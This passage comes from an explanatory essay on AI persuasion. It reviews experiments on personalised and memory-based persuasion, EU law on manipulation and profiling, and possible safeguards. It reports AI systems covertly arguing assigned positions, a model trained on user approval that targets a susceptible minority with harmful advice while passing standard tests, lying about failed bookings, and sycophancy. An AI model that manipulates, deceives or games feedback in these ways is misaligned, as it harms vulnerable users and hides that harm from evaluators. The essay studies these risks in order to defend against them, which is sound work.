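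Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models' information about each participant included the person's initial opinion and reasons for holding it. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average shift in opinion (0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalising added more than 1 point.

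Other methods added much more. Prompting models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. For open models, selecting replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion added 2.32 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who worries about manipulation should therefore worry about training for persuasion, even if the assistant has no information about its users.

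The studies by Salvi and Hackenburg may disagree partly because Salvi's debates limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the person mattered a lot. One of Hackenburg's models made an average of 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information. A model that makes that many claims will probably hit on a suitable argument anyway. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since Salvi's study was much smaller.

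People also reveal their objections as they talk, which makes a profile less useful. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that a model may not even need to work out what its target wants.

### Richer profiles and long-term memory

An assistant can learn much more about a user over months than six demographic facts. Experiments from 2026 use richer information, and their results also conflict.

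In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Participants didn't know that the AI was arguing for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it in advance. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values. For example, it fitted its analogies to their occupation and its description of the stakes to their income and household.

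Of the participants who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly double those of the rest. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. Matching the AI's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

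This study is the strongest evidence here that tailored arguments can steer a decision. But the stocks were comparably good, so nobody was talked into an obvious mistake, and people may be easier to persuade when they have little reason to prefer one option. The study also compared a detailed profile with no profile, so sorting users into a few types might have had much of the same effect.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the opposite. They told 407 people about a fictional city whose experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier, and then had an assistant argue against the experts. Explaining the arguments through a participant's job or hobbies made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone. Using both restored its persuasiveness, but did not raise it above that of the version with neither. In every condition, most people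 who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

A likely reason for the conflict is that income and household affect how someone should invest, whereas a hobby is irrelevant to flood defences. The assistant in the flood study also told participants it was using their background, which may have felt forced.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships over five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, had a profile of the person from a long survey, or knew nothing about them. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept impossible suggestions more often in a later task. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept plausible suggestions more often, and the number of personal details they disclosed grew faster. These two findings were exploratory and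 not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the effects were small.

The chatbot in that study wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular view, so the experiment shows little about systems that use memory to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes such a system. Its memory covers conversations with the same persona over several years and stores which persuasion strategies worked, any concessions, and an estimate of how persuaded the persona currently is.

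A record of what has changed someone's mind before fits the leverage argument much better than a demographic profile does, because it is direct evidence of what will persuade them, whereas their age is only a weak clue. None of the large experiments tested such a record, so their small effects are reassuring about demographic targeting but much less so about an assistant that has spent years learning what persuades one person.

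### When one category is enough

Sometimes a manipulator only needs to know a person's type. A fraudster with a list of people who have fallen for scams before doesn't need to know their tastes in detail. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* concludes that coarse targeting may also harm elections.

A model can learn such a category in training without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. In one experiment, most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged harmful choices. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the background information it received about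 each user. It gave them harmful advice and treated everyone else normally.

Training rewards a model for giving harmful encouragement to the users who approve of it. Suppose 98% of users score sound advice at +1 and harmful encouragement at −1, while the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while giving each group what it approves of scores 1. The model can gain the full 0.04 just by telling the two groups apart, so a more detailed user model would not raise its score further.

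Average scores can miss harm to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. At that rate, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user.

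Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Adding safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in one task, where the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how common this would be in practice. But a milder version of the problem has occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

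Stored profiles can encourage flattery too. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, though not in Llama 4 Scout. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a remembered belief or trait changes an answer that should be neutral. One remembered word, such as "conservative", could be enough to change the answer.

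### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two relevant AI practices. One is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Using a false deadline to press Lena into a mortgage she can't afford might qualify, but using it to sell her a cheap app probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small.

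The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Act defines vulnerability by type. Many of the susceptible users in the Williams experiment were gullible or dependent on a chatbot, and neither trait is on the list. A regulator would have to connect these traits to a listed vulnerability or rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

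The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that the bans can apply even if a company did not intend the harm. This matters when a model learns during training to exploit people. The recitals also say that the bans shouldn't affect common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more broadly. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate things such as someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. That covers both assigning a user to a type and representing them as a vector. Companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. People can object to being profiled for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must then stop.

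The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An assistant that merely words its advice persuasively leaves the decision to the user, so this rule will often not apply, even when the wording determines what the user does.

The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and from showing ads based on profiling to users they know are probably minors. These rules concern advertising, so they don't cover ordinary advice from an assistant.

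### Which safeguards would work

Users who can see their profiles can correct mistakes and delete what they no longer want to share. Akbulut and colleagues recommend making this information easy to find and remove. But seeing a profile gives users only weak protection against persuasion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) bases the finding in its title on three studies of political ads. Telling people that GPT-3 had tailored the iPhone ads to personalities didn't detectably weaken the effect either, and the investors who noticed the tailoring were still influenced. In the Williams experiment, the model singled out susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible, so someone who read such a description might not see what made them a target.

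Users would learn more if they could also see what the assistant is trying to achieve. Rahman and colleagues propose making its goals visible and giving users control over personalisation. An investor who knew that the AI had been told which ranking to defend might have given its arguments less weight, though the study didn't test this.

Purpose limits restrict what the assistant may do with information. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". A purpose limit could allow the assistant to use Lena's income to plan her budget, but not to judge how expensive a loan she would accept. It could also bar the assistant from storing which sales arguments have worked on her. Banning all records of what works would go too far, since a tutor needs to remember which explanations helped a pupil.

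The hardest safeguard to design is a separation between the user model and any commercial objective. The developer has to keep commercial interests out of the choice of recommendation as well as its wording. If a sponsor chooses the recommendation, using the user model to adjust only the wording can still influence users in the sponsor's favor. The stock experiment came close to this arrangement, and tailored framing changed people's decisions even though the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

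The separation also has to cover training. A company that shows no ads could still train its assistant on approval ratings or time spent in the app, which can reward exploitation just as sales can. Developers could check for this by sending an assistant the same request from simulated users who differ only in how dependent or easily led they seem, then comparing the advice. They would need to test many pairs, because a random sample of ordinary conversations contains too few of the people most at risk.
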